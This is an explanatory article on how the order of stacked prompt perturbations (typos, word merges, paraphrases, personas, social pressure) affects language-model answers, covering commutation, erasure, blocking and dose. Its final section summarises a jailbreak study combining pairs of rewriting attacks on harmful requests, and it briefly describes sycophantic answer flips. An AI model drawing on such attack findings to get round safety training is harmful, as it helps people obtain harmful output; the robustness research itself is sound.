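# Order dependence in stacked prompt perturbations

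## Prompt changes, stacks of changes and failures

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a language model, and most prompts can be changed slightly without changing the request. Take the question "What is the capital of France?" Someone could capitalise the first letter of each word and remove the space between "capital" and "of". Capitalising first gives "What Is The CapitalOf France?" Removing the space first gives "What Is The Capitalof France?", because "capitalof" is then a single word. The two prompts differ only in the case of one letter. A person would answer both the same way, but a language model might not.

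Researchers call a change like this a perturbation, or a stressor, when they make it deliberately to test whether the model's behaviour changes. Two or more perturbations, each applied to the result of the one before, form a stack. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes a software library of 68 perturbations from IBM Research, uses this same pair of edits on the words "hello world" to show that their order changes the text. The example doesn't show whether order also changes the model's answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on pairs of perturbations in both orders and reported that the order could change accuracy considerably.

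### How a model reads a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or white space. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). A familiar word is often a single token, but the tokenizer may split a misspelling of it into several rare fragments, so two strings that look nearly the same to a person can reach the model as quite different sequences. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues mention this in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) as a plausible reason why typos do harm. Sequence length alone can't explain the harm. In Tran's examples, a doubled space lengthened one question from seven tokens to nine, while writing "off" for "of" left another at twenty, and each edit turned a correct answer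 into a wrong one.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises those numbers through many layers. Attention lets one position use information from others. The model compares the position with the positions available to it, gives each a weight, and takes a weighted average of the information they hold. In the models discussed here, a token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens but not to later ones. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, "refund order please", the first word can attend only to itself, while the last word puts about 44% of its weight on "order", 31% on "refund" and 25% on itself.

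Because the model processes a prompt from left to right, an edit near the start can change its internal representation of everything after it, while an edit at the very end leaves the earlier representations unchanged. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) uses this mechanism to explain why putting the background before the question often gives different performance from putting the question first.

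To produce an answer, the model uses the representation at the last position to give every token in the vocabulary a score, *z*. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it increases. At a temperature of 1, four candidate tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 have probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The system picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Each token depends on any instructions from the developer, the earlier conversation, the prompt and the part of the answer already written.

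The model receives the finished text with no record of which edit came first. If two orders of editing a prompt produce exactly the same characters, any difference between the answers must have a cause other than the order.

### The main kinds of perturbation

Romanou and colleagues sort perturbations into four groups, and Tran sorts them into eleven families. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) sorts them into seven. The schemes overlap a lot, and one question is enough to illustrate most of the perturbations they include.

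| Kind of change | "Which is a renewable resource?" after the change |
|---|---|
| Character edit | Whcih is a renewable resource? |
| Word edit | Which is a renewableresource? |
| Padding | """""Which is a renewable resource?""""" |
| Formatting | The same words with a line break in mid-sentence, or inside a code block |
| Paraphrase | Which of these resources can renew itself? |
| Added context or persona | You are a geography teacher. Which is a renewable resource? |
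| Social pressure | A later message, after the model has replied: I think you are wrong. Are you sure? |

Character edits mostly imitate typing errors. For example, the instructions for generating these edits in *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) give "gello" and "ehllo" as versions of "hello". The rate of edits varies between studies and can be high. By default, *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of being selected for typos, and then gives each character in a selected word a 50% chance of being changed. Results for "typos" from different studies may therefore involve different edits, which is one of Tran's reasons for publishing a standard catalogue.

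Paraphrase raises a different difficulty, because a reworded question may no longer be the same question. Kostić and colleagues wrote two variants of an exam question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow. One kept the words and rearranged the clauses, while the other used synonyms, changing "motives" to "motivations" and the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". But "hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who knew the theory by name would also find the second version harder.

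Studies define "semantics-preserving" differently. Romanou and colleagues apply the term to a perturbation that leaves the correct answer unchanged and does not remove information needed to reach it. They used a language model to check 2,400 questions altered by the four kinds of edit most likely to break this rule. It found five failures, such as edits that damaged a phrase like "greater than". Tran used a broader definition, with a model judging whether the original and altered texts meant the same, and found lower preservation rates. The rate was 74% for word-level edits and lower for an added persona or emotional plea, which the model tended to classify as changing the message. The narrower definition is more useful for studying failures because it ensures that the correct answer is known. However, both checks compared a single perturbation with a clean original. Two edits that are harmless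 separately could still make a question unreadable together, so stacked edits also need to be checked in combination.

Added context can be a persona, a plea, an irrelevant but plausible sentence, or a long stretch of on-topic padding. Golsefid also appends instructions that conflict with the task, in five tiers that range from mild suggestions worded with "perhaps" or "consider" to a line falsely attributed to an administrator. The underlying arithmetic problem and its answer stay the same.

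Social pressure tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up its answer because the user objects, without new evidence. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that applies this pressure at four increasing strengths: a bare objection, an added claim of expertise, an invented justification and a fake citation.

### Accidents and attacks, one turn and several

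Some of these changes happen by accident every day, while others only make sense as an attack. Tran's catalogue includes changes that an ordinary user could produce and that keep the prompt's meaning. It excludes changes that add instructions, such as a command hidden in invisible characters, or otherwise alter the task. Replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter is included, even though forgers use the same trick, because the text reads the same and the swap adds no instructions.

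When prompt changes are accidental, nobody chooses their order, so the average over orders is the natural measure. An attacker can try every order and keep the one that works, so the worst case matters more.

Tests also differ in whether the model answers before the pressure is applied. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses both designs. In its single-turn version, the question and the pressure are in one prompt, and the model answers once. In the multi-turn version, the model answers the plain question first and the pressure follows in a second message, so the model's own reasoning and answer are part of its input when it reconsiders. Moving an objection from after the answer to before it changes its content as well as its timing. Gupta and colleagues point out that an objection placed before any answer has to name an alternative, because there is nothing yet to object to, whereas a follow-up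 such as "are you sure?" need not.

### What counts as a failure

The most obvious failure is a wrong answer. Tran describes a model that correctly chose trees as the renewable resource but chose aluminium when the question read "Which isss aaaa renewable resource?" Tasks with longer outputs can fail in other ways. Romanou and colleagues found models copying split words from the prompt into the code they were writing, which broke the program even though its logic was sound.

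A flip is a change in the model's answer to the same question between two versions of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues separate flips away from the correct answer from flips towards it. Accuracy alone can hide both, because they offset each other. In Tran's data, swapping easily confused words, such as "of" and "off", lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points, or about ten questions out of 1,172, yet around fifty answers changed on each model. If all fifty had changed between right and wrong, roughly thirty would have become wrong and twenty would have become right. Two orders of a stack could likewise have the same accuracy but fail on different questions.

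A flip also does not show that the model found anything persuasive. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4–11% of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?", which contains no information.

In other tests, a model fails by complying or refusing when it should not. It might follow a hidden command (unwanted compliance) or turn down an ordinary question because its odd spelling looks suspicious (unwanted refusal). Refusal is sometimes correct, however. Golsefid includes unanswerable questions that leave out a necessary quantity or rest on an impossible premise, and gives full marks for rejecting or flagging the problem and zero for a confident number. An edit that makes a question unanswerable is not semantics-preserving, because it changes the correct response, and a study that includes such an edit in a stack has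 to score the result against the new correct response.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. The familiar cause is sampling, in which the system picks each token at random according to the probabilities. In the toy example above, the 20% candidate is chosen one time in five. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the leading candidate's probability from 64% to 45%, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises it to 87%. At a temperature of zero, systems normally take the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding, and in principle the output should then repeat exactly.

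In practice, the same prompt often doesn't produce the same output. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting the enormous number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of its additions. The scores for one person's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, this is enough to swap their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may diverge. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats this as an unsolved practical problem.

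*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several types of processor and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Small edits can presumably also change the output in that middle range, which makes it hard to tell by eye whether the processor or the edit caused a change. Providers may also replace a model with a new version under the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, so someone who tests one order this week and the other next month may be comparing two models.

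The noise floor is the rate of flips across repeated runs of the same prompt, and an effect of order has to exceed it. Romanou and colleagues used one run per altered question, which they say cannot separate chance from the effect of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues drew twenty answers per question in each condition at a temperature of 0.7. They also wanted to avoid relying on a single greedy answer, which would make a model that gives way to pressure in a fifth of its tries appear never to give way.

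### Three meanings of "order"

In the capital-of-France example, "order" means order of application, or which perturbation in a stack comes first. The model receives only the finished text, so this kind of order can matter only when the edits don't commute, meaning that applying them in a different order produces a different text.

Arrangement is the position of each piece of content in the finished prompt, regardless of how it got there. Two prompts differ in arrangement if one places a passage before a question and the other places it after, even if nobody edited either prompt.

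Swapping two of the user's messages in a conversation may also change the model's replies to them, and those replies become part of what the model reads next. In an ordinary multi-turn test, an experimenter can fix the user's messages but not the model's replies.

The order in which changes are applied is easy to confuse with the order of the text in the final prompt, because one can produce the other. Adding a persona to the front of a prompt and then an urgent plea in front of that puts the plea first, while applying the same changes in the opposite order puts the persona first. If accuracy differs between the two prompts, the arrangement of the text alone may be the cause. Typing the two lines in each order from the start, without a stack of edits, would produce the same difference.

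## What it means for two prompt changes to commute

Two operations commute if doing them in either order gives the same result. Adding 3 and adding 5 commute, but adding 3 and doubling do not. Starting from 10, adding first gives 26 and doubling first gives 23. With prompt changes, "the result" could be the finished prompt, a model's answers to it, or the set of questions the model gets wrong. Two edits can commute in one sense but not another, so a claim that order matters is incomplete without specifying which sense is meant.

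### The same text

Write *p* for the original prompt, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ for two edits (the letter no longer stands for temperature). Then *T*₂(*T*₁(*p*)) is the text that results from applying *T*₁ to the prompt and *T*₂ to the outcome. The edits commute in text, for this prompt, if

$$T_2(T_1(p)) = T_1(T_2(p))$$

*HOMRS* (2021) describes a method for testing neural networks that process images. The method applies several changes to a picture, one after another, and tests the network only on the final picture. A single-turn prompt test has the same structure.

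Two edits, deletion and merging, can be applied to the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Deletion removes "is", "the" and "of" wherever they appear as separate words. Merging joins the words in pairs, starting from the left.

| Order | After one edit | After both edits |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, then merge | What capital France? | Whatcapital France? |
| Merge, then delete | Whatis thecapital ofFrance? | Whatis thecapital ofFrance? |

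Merging first makes the three small words part of longer ones, so there is nothing to delete and every letter of the original remains. Deleting first removes those three words, so the final texts differ by more than a space. Romanou and colleagues use both kinds of edit in *Brittlebench*, but they choose the words to merge at random, with a default 30% chance for each word.

Other pairs do commute. Capitalising the question and adding five quotation marks at each end gives """""WHAT IS THE CAPITAL OF FRANCE?""""" in either order, because capitalising changes only the letters and the quotation marks are simply added around them.

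The same pair of edits may commute on one prompt but not on another. "Define photosynthesis" contains none of the three small words, so deletion and merging give "Definephotosynthesis" in either order. Such questions cannot contribute to an order effect, so including them lowers the average effect. If both orders produce the same text for half the questions in a test, an order gap of 4 percentage points over the whole test means, apart from chance variation, a gap of 8 points on the questions where the order changed the text.

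Random edits need a different definition. An edit that doubles one randomly chosen letter might produce "Whatt is the capital of France?" on one run and "What is the cappital of France?" on the next, so even two runs in the same order will rarely match. The sensible comparison is between the probabilities of all the texts that each order could produce. Two random edits commute in text if, for every text *x*,

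$$\Pr[T_2(T_1(p)) = x] = \Pr[T_1(T_2(p)) = x]$$

Doubling a random letter and switching to capitals commute in this sense. The question has 24 letters, so either order produces "WHATT IS THE CAPITAL OF FRANCE?" with probability 1 in 24.

Now suppose that merging joins just one pair of neighbouring words, chosen at random. After deletion, "What capital France?" has two gaps to close, so the result is "Whatcapital France?" or "What capitalFrance?", each with a probability of one half. The original question has five gaps. Merging first and then deleting whichever small words are still separate gives one of five texts, each with a probability of one fifth:

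- Whatis capital France?
- What isthe capital France?
- What thecapital France?
- What capitalof France?
- What capital ofFrance?

None of these can arise when deletion comes first, so the edits do not commute.

When the changes are random, two texts produced in different orders may differ because of the order or because of the random choices. Using the same random seed for both doesn't fully solve this. A number that selects the fourth gap in a six-word question has to select a different gap if deletion has already cut the question to three words. Generating many texts in each order is safer.

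### The same answers

Write *P*(*a* | *x*) for the probability that a model gives answer *a* to text *x*. Two edits commute in answers if, for every possible answer,

$$P(a \mid T_2(T_1(p))) = P(a \mid T_1(T_2(p)))$$

In a single-turn test, two orders that give the same text must also give the same answer probabilities. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response *r*, made up of *n* tokens, is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

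$$P(r \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

If *x* is the same, every factor on the right is the same, and so is the product. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that state it, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so it is the same too. So if two orders of editing produce identical prompts, and the model is right in 93 of 100 runs for one order and 89 of 100 for the other, the difference is due to chance.

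The proof assumes that the model and its settings stay fixed and that the calculation depends only on the text. Commercial services often break the last assumption. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when identical prompts were repeated at a temperature of zero, gpt-4o-mini's output differed roughly a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b's less than a tenth of the time. Many of those differences may be only in wording.

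Many servers store the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. This can cause such differences, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of order. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse with greedy decoding and one request at a time. Repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations with reuse switched off, but with it switched on, the output could depend on what the server had processed earlier. For a model with its weights rounded to four bits, fresh and reused calculations each gave perfectly repeatable responses to 100 maths problems, but the two sets of responses differed on 43 of them. With 16-bit weights, they differed on only two.

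Suppose an experimenter always sends the delete-first prompt before the merge-first prompt. Where the two prompts are identical, the server calculates the answer afresh for the first and reuses stored work for the second. Any resulting difference between the answers would recur in every repetition, so averaging would not remove it. The difference would come from the order in which the prompts were sent, not the order of the edits. Switching reuse off avoids the problem.

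Identical texts always produce identical answer probabilities, but a model can also give the same answer to different texts. A capable model would presumably answer "Paris" to both "Whatcapital France?" and "Whatis thecapital ofFrance?". In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on sets of rewordings that they had carefully checked to make sure the meaning stayed the same. On competition maths problems, GPT-4.1's answers fell under more than one label, such as correct and incorrect, in only 7.69% of the sets. A much smaller model, Qwen-3 0.6B, gave mixed results in 47.55% of the sets on easier, grade-school problems. How much a difference in text affects the answers depends heavily on the model and the task.

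Whether two prompt changes commute also depends on how strongly the model favours its leading answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* recorded the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens at each step and checked whether the tiny numerical differences caused by reuse had changed the choice. With four-bit weights, the token changed at two of the three positions where the gap was below 0.01, but at none of the 8,038 positions where it was above 3. Edits to the text can move scores by much more than rounding does, but they still have to close the gap to change the answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) rearranged the options in multiple-choice questions and found that flips were concentrated where the two leading options were close in probability. In a typical case, a question that flipped had a smaller gap than one that did not about 85% of the time.

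Greedy decoding can hide an effect of order. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% after one order of edits and 70% after the other, greedy decoding returns "Paris" both times.

When edits are random, the probability of an answer is an average over the texts that an order can produce. In the example of the single random merge, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 for one of the two delete-first texts, 0.7 for the other, and 0.8 for each of the five merge-first texts, so both orders would average 0.8. If each wrong answer also had the same average probability under both orders, the edits would commute in answers even though the two orders never produce the same text.

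### The same failures

Two prompt edits commute in failures if the model gets the same set of questions wrong in both orders. Edits that give the same answers in both orders also give the same failures, provided that the marking doesn't change. The failures can also stay the same when the answers change, as when a model names Lyon as the capital of France after one order and Marseille after the other. *Bits or permutations* (2026), which tested small models on multiple-choice questions, counted these flips between two wrong answers separately because they don't affect accuracy. Their share of all flips grew as accuracy fell, since a model that is wrong more often has more wrong answers to switch between.

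The gains and losses that cancel out in accuracy can be large. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model gets 30 wrong in each order. Accuracy is 70% both times and the order gap is zero. But if only 10 questions are wrong in both orders, the full picture is this:

| | Wrong when merging comes first | Right when merging comes first |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong when deletion comes first** | 10 | 20 |
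| **Right when deletion comes first** | 20 | 50 |

Forty questions change between right and wrong. The same two accuracy figures would fit any even number of changes from zero, if the same 30 questions failed each time, to 60, if no question failed twice. The example is extreme because only ten questions fail in both orders, and about nine would do so by coincidence if failures in the two orders were unrelated. Some questions in a real test are hard under any edit, so the overlap should normally be larger and the number of changes smaller.

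Experiments with other kinds of change do show this cancelling. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's answer to a question's original wording with its most common answer across the rewordings. For Qwen-3 1.7B on questions about popular misconceptions, the two accuracies were identical, but the answer's label changed on 23.12% of the questions. Some of those changes may have been between a wrong answer and no answer, since "not attempted" was one of the possible labels.

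Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before exam questions. The accuracy of gpt-4.1 on one benchmark changed by 0.0 percentage points, but the probability of a correct answer on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points, after subtracting the movement expected from chance. This shows that stable accuracy is weak evidence that a model still fails on the same questions, although the experiment did not compare two orders of a stack.

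When a model samples its answers, a question may be wrong on some runs and right on others, so the set of failed questions is not fixed. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by estimating, from repeated runs, the probability that the model answers each question correctly. The same method works for order. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability of a correct answer to question *i* when *T*₁ comes first, and *u*ᵢ the probability when *T*₂ comes first. Over *N* questions, two quantities describe the effect:

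$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - u_i) \qquad\qquad I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|s_i - u_i|$$

*G* is the order gap in accuracy, in which gains and losses on different questions cancel. *I* is the average absolute difference between the two orders on each question, so it is never smaller than the absolute value of *G*. In the example with 100 questions, if each question is always right or always wrong in a given order, *G* is 0 and *I* is 0.4. Two changes commute in failures only if *I* is zero.

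An estimate of *I* from a limited number of runs is nearly always above zero, because chance differences also count as positive. So it has to be compared with the noise floor. In one comparison in *Same Request, Different Answer*, the four-bit model solved 180 of 200 maths problems with fresh calculations and 180 with reused ones, but four problems changed between right and wrong even though the prompts were identical.

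### Whether order has to matter

The capital-of-France example makes it tempting to think that order must always matter. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Whichever edit comes first changes the text.
2. The other edit then acts on the changed text, so it does something different from what it would have done to the original.
3. The two orders therefore produce different final texts.
4. A model that reads different texts gives different answers.

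Each step can fail. An edit may find nothing to change, as when deletion is applied to "Define photosynthesis". More often, step 2 fails because the second edit does exactly what it would have done to the original text. This happens when the edits affect separate parts of the prompt. If one edit puts "You are a geography teacher." before the question and the other puts "Please answer quickly." after it, both orders give the same prompt. The parts can be close together. For example, deleting "the" and deleting "of" commute even when both words are in the same short question.

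Whether two edits affect separate parts of a prompt depends on how much of the prompt each one can change. Suppose one edit adds the sentence about the geography teacher and the other introduces random typos. If the typos can fall anywhere in the prompt, the added sentence can contain typos only if it was added first. If the typos are confined to the question, the edits commute. You therefore can't tell from a description such as "persona plus typos" whether the order can matter.

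Step 3 can fail even when the later edit does behave differently. Suppose one edit puts the whole question in lower case and another puts only its first letter in lower case. The smaller edit changes nothing if it comes second, but both orders produce "what is the capital of france?" because the larger edit includes the smaller one. If one edit erases another in only one of the orders, as when a rewording corrects earlier typos, the final texts will usually differ.

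Taken literally, step 4 is nearly always true. Different texts lead to different calculations, which would give every answer exactly the same probability only by coincidence. But a probability difference of a thousandth of a percentage point has no practical importance, and a model may be almost insensitive to a difference in wording that is obvious to a reader. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 78.50% for Qwen3-8B on the clean questions and 78.52% with some words merged. Those averages, each from a single run, give no sign that merging reduced accuracy overall.

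A model can tolerate one of the edits and still be sensitive to their order, because order matters whenever the model responds differently to the two final texts. Deleting small words lowered performance by 5.94 percentage points in the same model that merging barely affected. In the capital-of-France example, merging first protects the small words from deletion, so this model might do better when merging comes first. This prediction is based on the effects of single edits, and only a test of both orders could confirm it.

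The argument shows that order can matter, but not how much it matters or which order is worse. The direction may be especially hard to predict. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with meaningless words, results tended to change more on questions where a model was already uncertain, with a modest correlation of 0.21, but that uncertainty barely predicted whether the model would do better or worse.

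## How an earlier edit alters what a later edit does

When two edits do not commute in text, one has usually interfered with the other. This can happen in four ways. A later edit may erase an earlier one. An earlier edit may block a later one by removing whatever it would have changed, give it a different target, or alter its dose, meaning the number of changes it makes. If one edit is erased or blocked, the experiment tests only the other, even though it appears to test both.

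### Erasing an earlier edit

Suppose one edit adds typos to a question, giving "Waht is the captial of France?", and a second edit has a language model paraphrase it. The paraphraser will probably remove the typos and write something like "Which city is France's capital?", so the test uses a clean paraphrase. If the paraphrase comes first, the typos are added to the new wording, and the test uses a prompt like "Whcih city is France's captial?"

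There is some evidence that models repair text like this. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested Qwen3-30B on grade-school maths problems with noise characters inserted. In some responses, the model wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. It rewrote the problem more often when the researchers told it to remove the noise or showed it one example of doing so, and in one of those two conditions it did so in 99.5% of responses. These counts include rewrites that contained errors or left out important information. The model was solving problems rather than paraphrasing them, but a paraphraser also has to work out which words the writer meant.

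Simple rules can erase each other too. One edit in Tran's catalogue turns straight quotation marks into curly ones and another does the reverse, so the model receives whichever style was applied last. Erasing an edit doesn't always restore the original. Adding accents to the vowels of a question about a café and then stripping all accents leaves "cafe", because the second edit also removes the accent that was there originally.

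Persistence means that the effect of an earlier edit remains in the text after a later one. It can be partial, as when a paraphraser repairs 45 of 50 typos and leaves five. A yes-or-no record of persistence would be the same for that prompt as for one with all 50.

Researchers found this problem with images before they found it with prompts. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained ten neural networks, one per digit, to alter pictures of handwritten digits so that a classifier would misread them as the network's assigned digit. When each network altered the original picture separately, all ten succeeded on 283 of 1,000 pictures. When the networks ran in sequence from 0 to 9, each altering the previous one's output, all ten succeeded on 741. The earlier edits had faded the original digit, which made it easier for later edits to fool the classifier.

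However, the earlier edits often failed to persist. Each network was also trained to keep the classifier's previous first choice in second place, so turning an 8 into a 0 and then into a 1 should have produced the ranking 1, 0, 8. The sequence did not preserve rankings like this. Baluja and Fischer's explanation is that a later network could erase the small changes an earlier one had made. They report only one sequence, so the experiment shows that successive edits interfere but doesn't measure an effect of order.

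### Blocking a later edit

An edit that deletes "is", "the" and "of" matches only those exact words. If an earlier typo has turned "the" into "teh", it blocks the deletion of that word, and the result is "What teh capital France?" If the deletion comes first, "the" is gone and the typo has to fall somewhere else. The earlier example of merging "the" into "thecapital" is also a case of blocking.

Linguists studying pronunciation rules call this bleeding order, a term Paul Kiparsky used in 1968. In "books", an English rule turns the plural's final *z* sound into an *s* because it follows a voiceless consonant. In "buses", another rule first inserts a vowel before the *z*, so the *z* no longer follows a voiceless consonant and stays as it is.

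Some testing software is designed to block certain edits. TextFlint, a toolkit for testing language-processing systems, marks words that have been modified, and its word-substitution edits skip them. TextAttack, a similar toolkit, has optional rules against changing a word twice and against changing words below a chosen length. If the minimum is five letters, an edit could change "France" but not "Fr" or "ance", the pieces that an earlier edit might have split it into.

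A rule that protects modified words from further edits can make the result depend on the order of the edits. For example, one edit might switch the question "What color is the sky?" to British spelling, and another might replace "color" or "colour" with "hue". Without protection, both orders give "What hue is the sky?" If the software marks modified words and keeps those marks for the next edit, changing the spelling first gives "What colour is the sky?", because the second edit skips the marked word. Replacing the word first still gives "hue".

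When Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of edits in both orders, they tried to stop the second edit from overwriting the first. Erasure is therefore a less likely explanation for the differences they found between orders, but the other three remain possible.

### Changing the target

An earlier edit can also create a target for a later one. For example, one edit might contract phrases and another might drop apostrophes. If the instruction is "Do not include the unit", contracting first gives "Don't include the unit", and dropping the apostrophe then gives "Dont include the unit". In the other order, there is no apostrophe to drop, so the result is "Don't include the unit". Linguists call the first order a feeding order.

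Sometimes an earlier edit changes a target that the later edit would have had anyway. Dropping the apostrophe from "it's" gives "its". Tran's swap of easily confused words includes this pair, so a later swap could turn "its" back into "it's" and restore the original text. If the swap comes first, it produces "its", which has no apostrophe to drop, so the mistake stays in the prompt.

An earlier edit can also lead a later one to change what a question means. Suppose the first edit changes "capital" to "capitol". Most readers would still understand "What is the capitol of France?", but a paraphraser might take the word literally and write "In which building does the French parliament meet?" Paris is no longer the right answer. If the paraphrase comes first and reads "Which city is France's seat of government?", there is no "capital" left to misspell. Each edit would probably pass a check for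 preserving meaning on its own, but the two together fail it when the misspelling comes first.

### Changing the dose

Many edits work at a fixed rate, so they make more changes to a longer text. Suppose one edit gives each word a 50% chance of receiving one typo, and another splits exactly 30% of the words in two. Applied to 100 words, the two orders have different expected results:

| | Typos first | Splitting first |
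|---|---|---|
| Separate pieces when the typos are added | 100 | 130 |
| Typos | 50 | 65 |
| Original words containing a typo | 50 | 57.5 |

Splitting 30 of the 100 words in two leaves 130 pieces, and a 50% chance of a typo in each piece gives 65 typos on average. The last row rises more slowly because two typos can land in the same original word. Each of the 70 unsplit words has a 50% chance of a typo, which gives an average of 35 words with typos. Each of the 30 split words has two chances of a typo, so it has a 75% chance of at least one, which adds 22.5 for a total of 57.5.

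If *n* is the number of words, *q* the chance of a typo in each word and *f* the fraction of words split in two, the expected number of typos is *nq* when typos come first and *nq*(1 + *f*) when splitting comes first. At a splitting rate of 30%, splitting first therefore gives 30% more typos on average, whatever the typo rate. Merging words first has the opposite effect. In a 100-word prompt with a 50% typo rate, joining 30 separate pairs of words leaves 70 words, which reduces the expected number of typos from 50 to 35.

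*Brittlebench* uses the rates of 50% and 30% by default, but its typos also depend on a second 50% chance for each character. In an idealised version of that rule, every letter has a 25% chance of changing, whether or not an earlier edit has split its word. A text of 500 letters would have about 125 altered letters in either order, but splitting first would spread them over more words. Splitting first would therefore raise the dose if you count damaged words, but not if you count damaged letters.

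A cap on the number of changes can also remove the difference. TextFlint's basic word-substitution edit changes 10% of words by default, up to a maximum of ten. A 100-word sentence would receive ten changes, even if an earlier edit had split it into 130 pieces. A 50-word sentence would receive five, or six or seven if an earlier edit had split it into 65 pieces. The earlier edit could therefore increase the number of later changes in short questions but not in long ones.

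An effect of order may therefore be only an effect of quantity. When Romanou and colleagues gave two large models prompts with increasing numbers of typos, accuracy fell fairly steadily. If accuracy is lower when splitting comes first, the 15 extra typos might account for the whole gap. One way to check is to apply typos first at a rate of 65%, which also gives 65 typos, and then split. If the gap closes, quantity is the likely explanation. The match isn't perfect, because the typos would affect 65 of the original words instead of 57.5. Quantity matters less for some other edits. In Romanou and colleagues' experiment, adding more spaces or blank lines around the prompt often made little difference.

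### A study of 132 ordered pairs

Persistence matters particularly in research on attacks, where people often combine several changes hoping for a stronger result. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works for jailbreaks, which are changes to a harmful request that lead a safety-trained model to comply when it should refuse. The researchers took 12 kinds of rewriting, applied every ordered pair of different kinds, 132 in all, to 520 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, and sent the results to three older models. Used alone, the 12 kinds of rewriting succeeded on average 14.8% of the time on gpt-3.5-turbo, 7.0% on gpt-4-turbo and 11.9% on deepseek-chat.

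A pair had to pass two tests. The first was persistence. For each kind of rewriting, a language model acting as a classifier judged whether its characteristic trace was present in the final prompt, and a prompt counted only if both traces were there. The second test compared success rates. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the success rates of the two steps used alone, and *A*₁₂ the success rate of the pair on the prompts where both traces persisted. The pair passed if

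$$A_{12} > \max(A_1, A_2)$$

Comparing a pair of steps with the more successful of the two prevents a strong step from making a weak one look useful. If one step succeeds 5% of the time and the other 40%, a pair that succeeds 30% of the time is six times as effective as the weaker step but worse than the stronger one alone. Bugnot and colleagues found that most apparent gains were improvements over only the weaker step. Beating both steps is only one possible standard, and a pair could meet it while doing less than the sum of their separate effects.

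When a character-level change came first, one of the two steps often left no trace. For many of these pairs, almost no prompts, or none at all, had both traces. It is unclear from the count alone whether the second rewriter had repaired the characters (erasure) or had failed to make its own change to the garbled text (blocking). Steps that changed the framing of a request but not its characters tended to persist better. One of them left both traces in an average of about 420 of the 520 prompts. But persistence did not guarantee an effect. One group of pairs preserved both traces in an average of 338 prompts and succeeded on only 0.76% of them.

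Depending on the model, only 5–14% of the 132 ordered pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests. No pair outperformed both of its individual steps on all three models. If an attacker combines steps without further search, a second step is therefore more likely to be useless or harmful to the attack than helpful.

The exact percentages are less secure, partly because the researchers removed every pair whose count of prompts preserving both traces fell below the median for that model. They did this to avoid calculating success rates from a handful of prompts. But the filter removes about half the pairs whatever the data look like, so the study's conclusion that roughly half of all pairs fail to preserve both changes is largely a product of the filter. Among the pairs that remained for the second test, the pass rate was about twice as high, roughly 10–28%. The filter was also fairly lenient.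 On deepseek-chat the median was 134, so a pair could stay in even if both traces were missing from almost three-quarters of its prompts.

The comparison of success rates is also weak because the rates for single steps cover all 520 requests, while the rate for a pair covers only the prompts where both traces persisted. Suppose a step succeeds on 28% of the easiest quarter of requests and 4% of the rest, which averages 10%. If both traces persist only on the easiest quarter and the second step adds nothing, the pair will score 28%, which looks like a large improvement. The bias could run the other way if both traces persist mainly on difficult requests.

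Some pairs could easily switch between passing and failing in a repeat. The rewriters are language models whose output varies between runs, so repeating a pair would produce a new set of prompts. By contrast, the 63 rule-based edits that Tran checked gave identical output in 20 repeats across five seeds. The target model's reply can also vary. A pair passed if it beat its members by any margin, but with 134 prompts and a true success rate of 10%, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about 2.6 percentage points.

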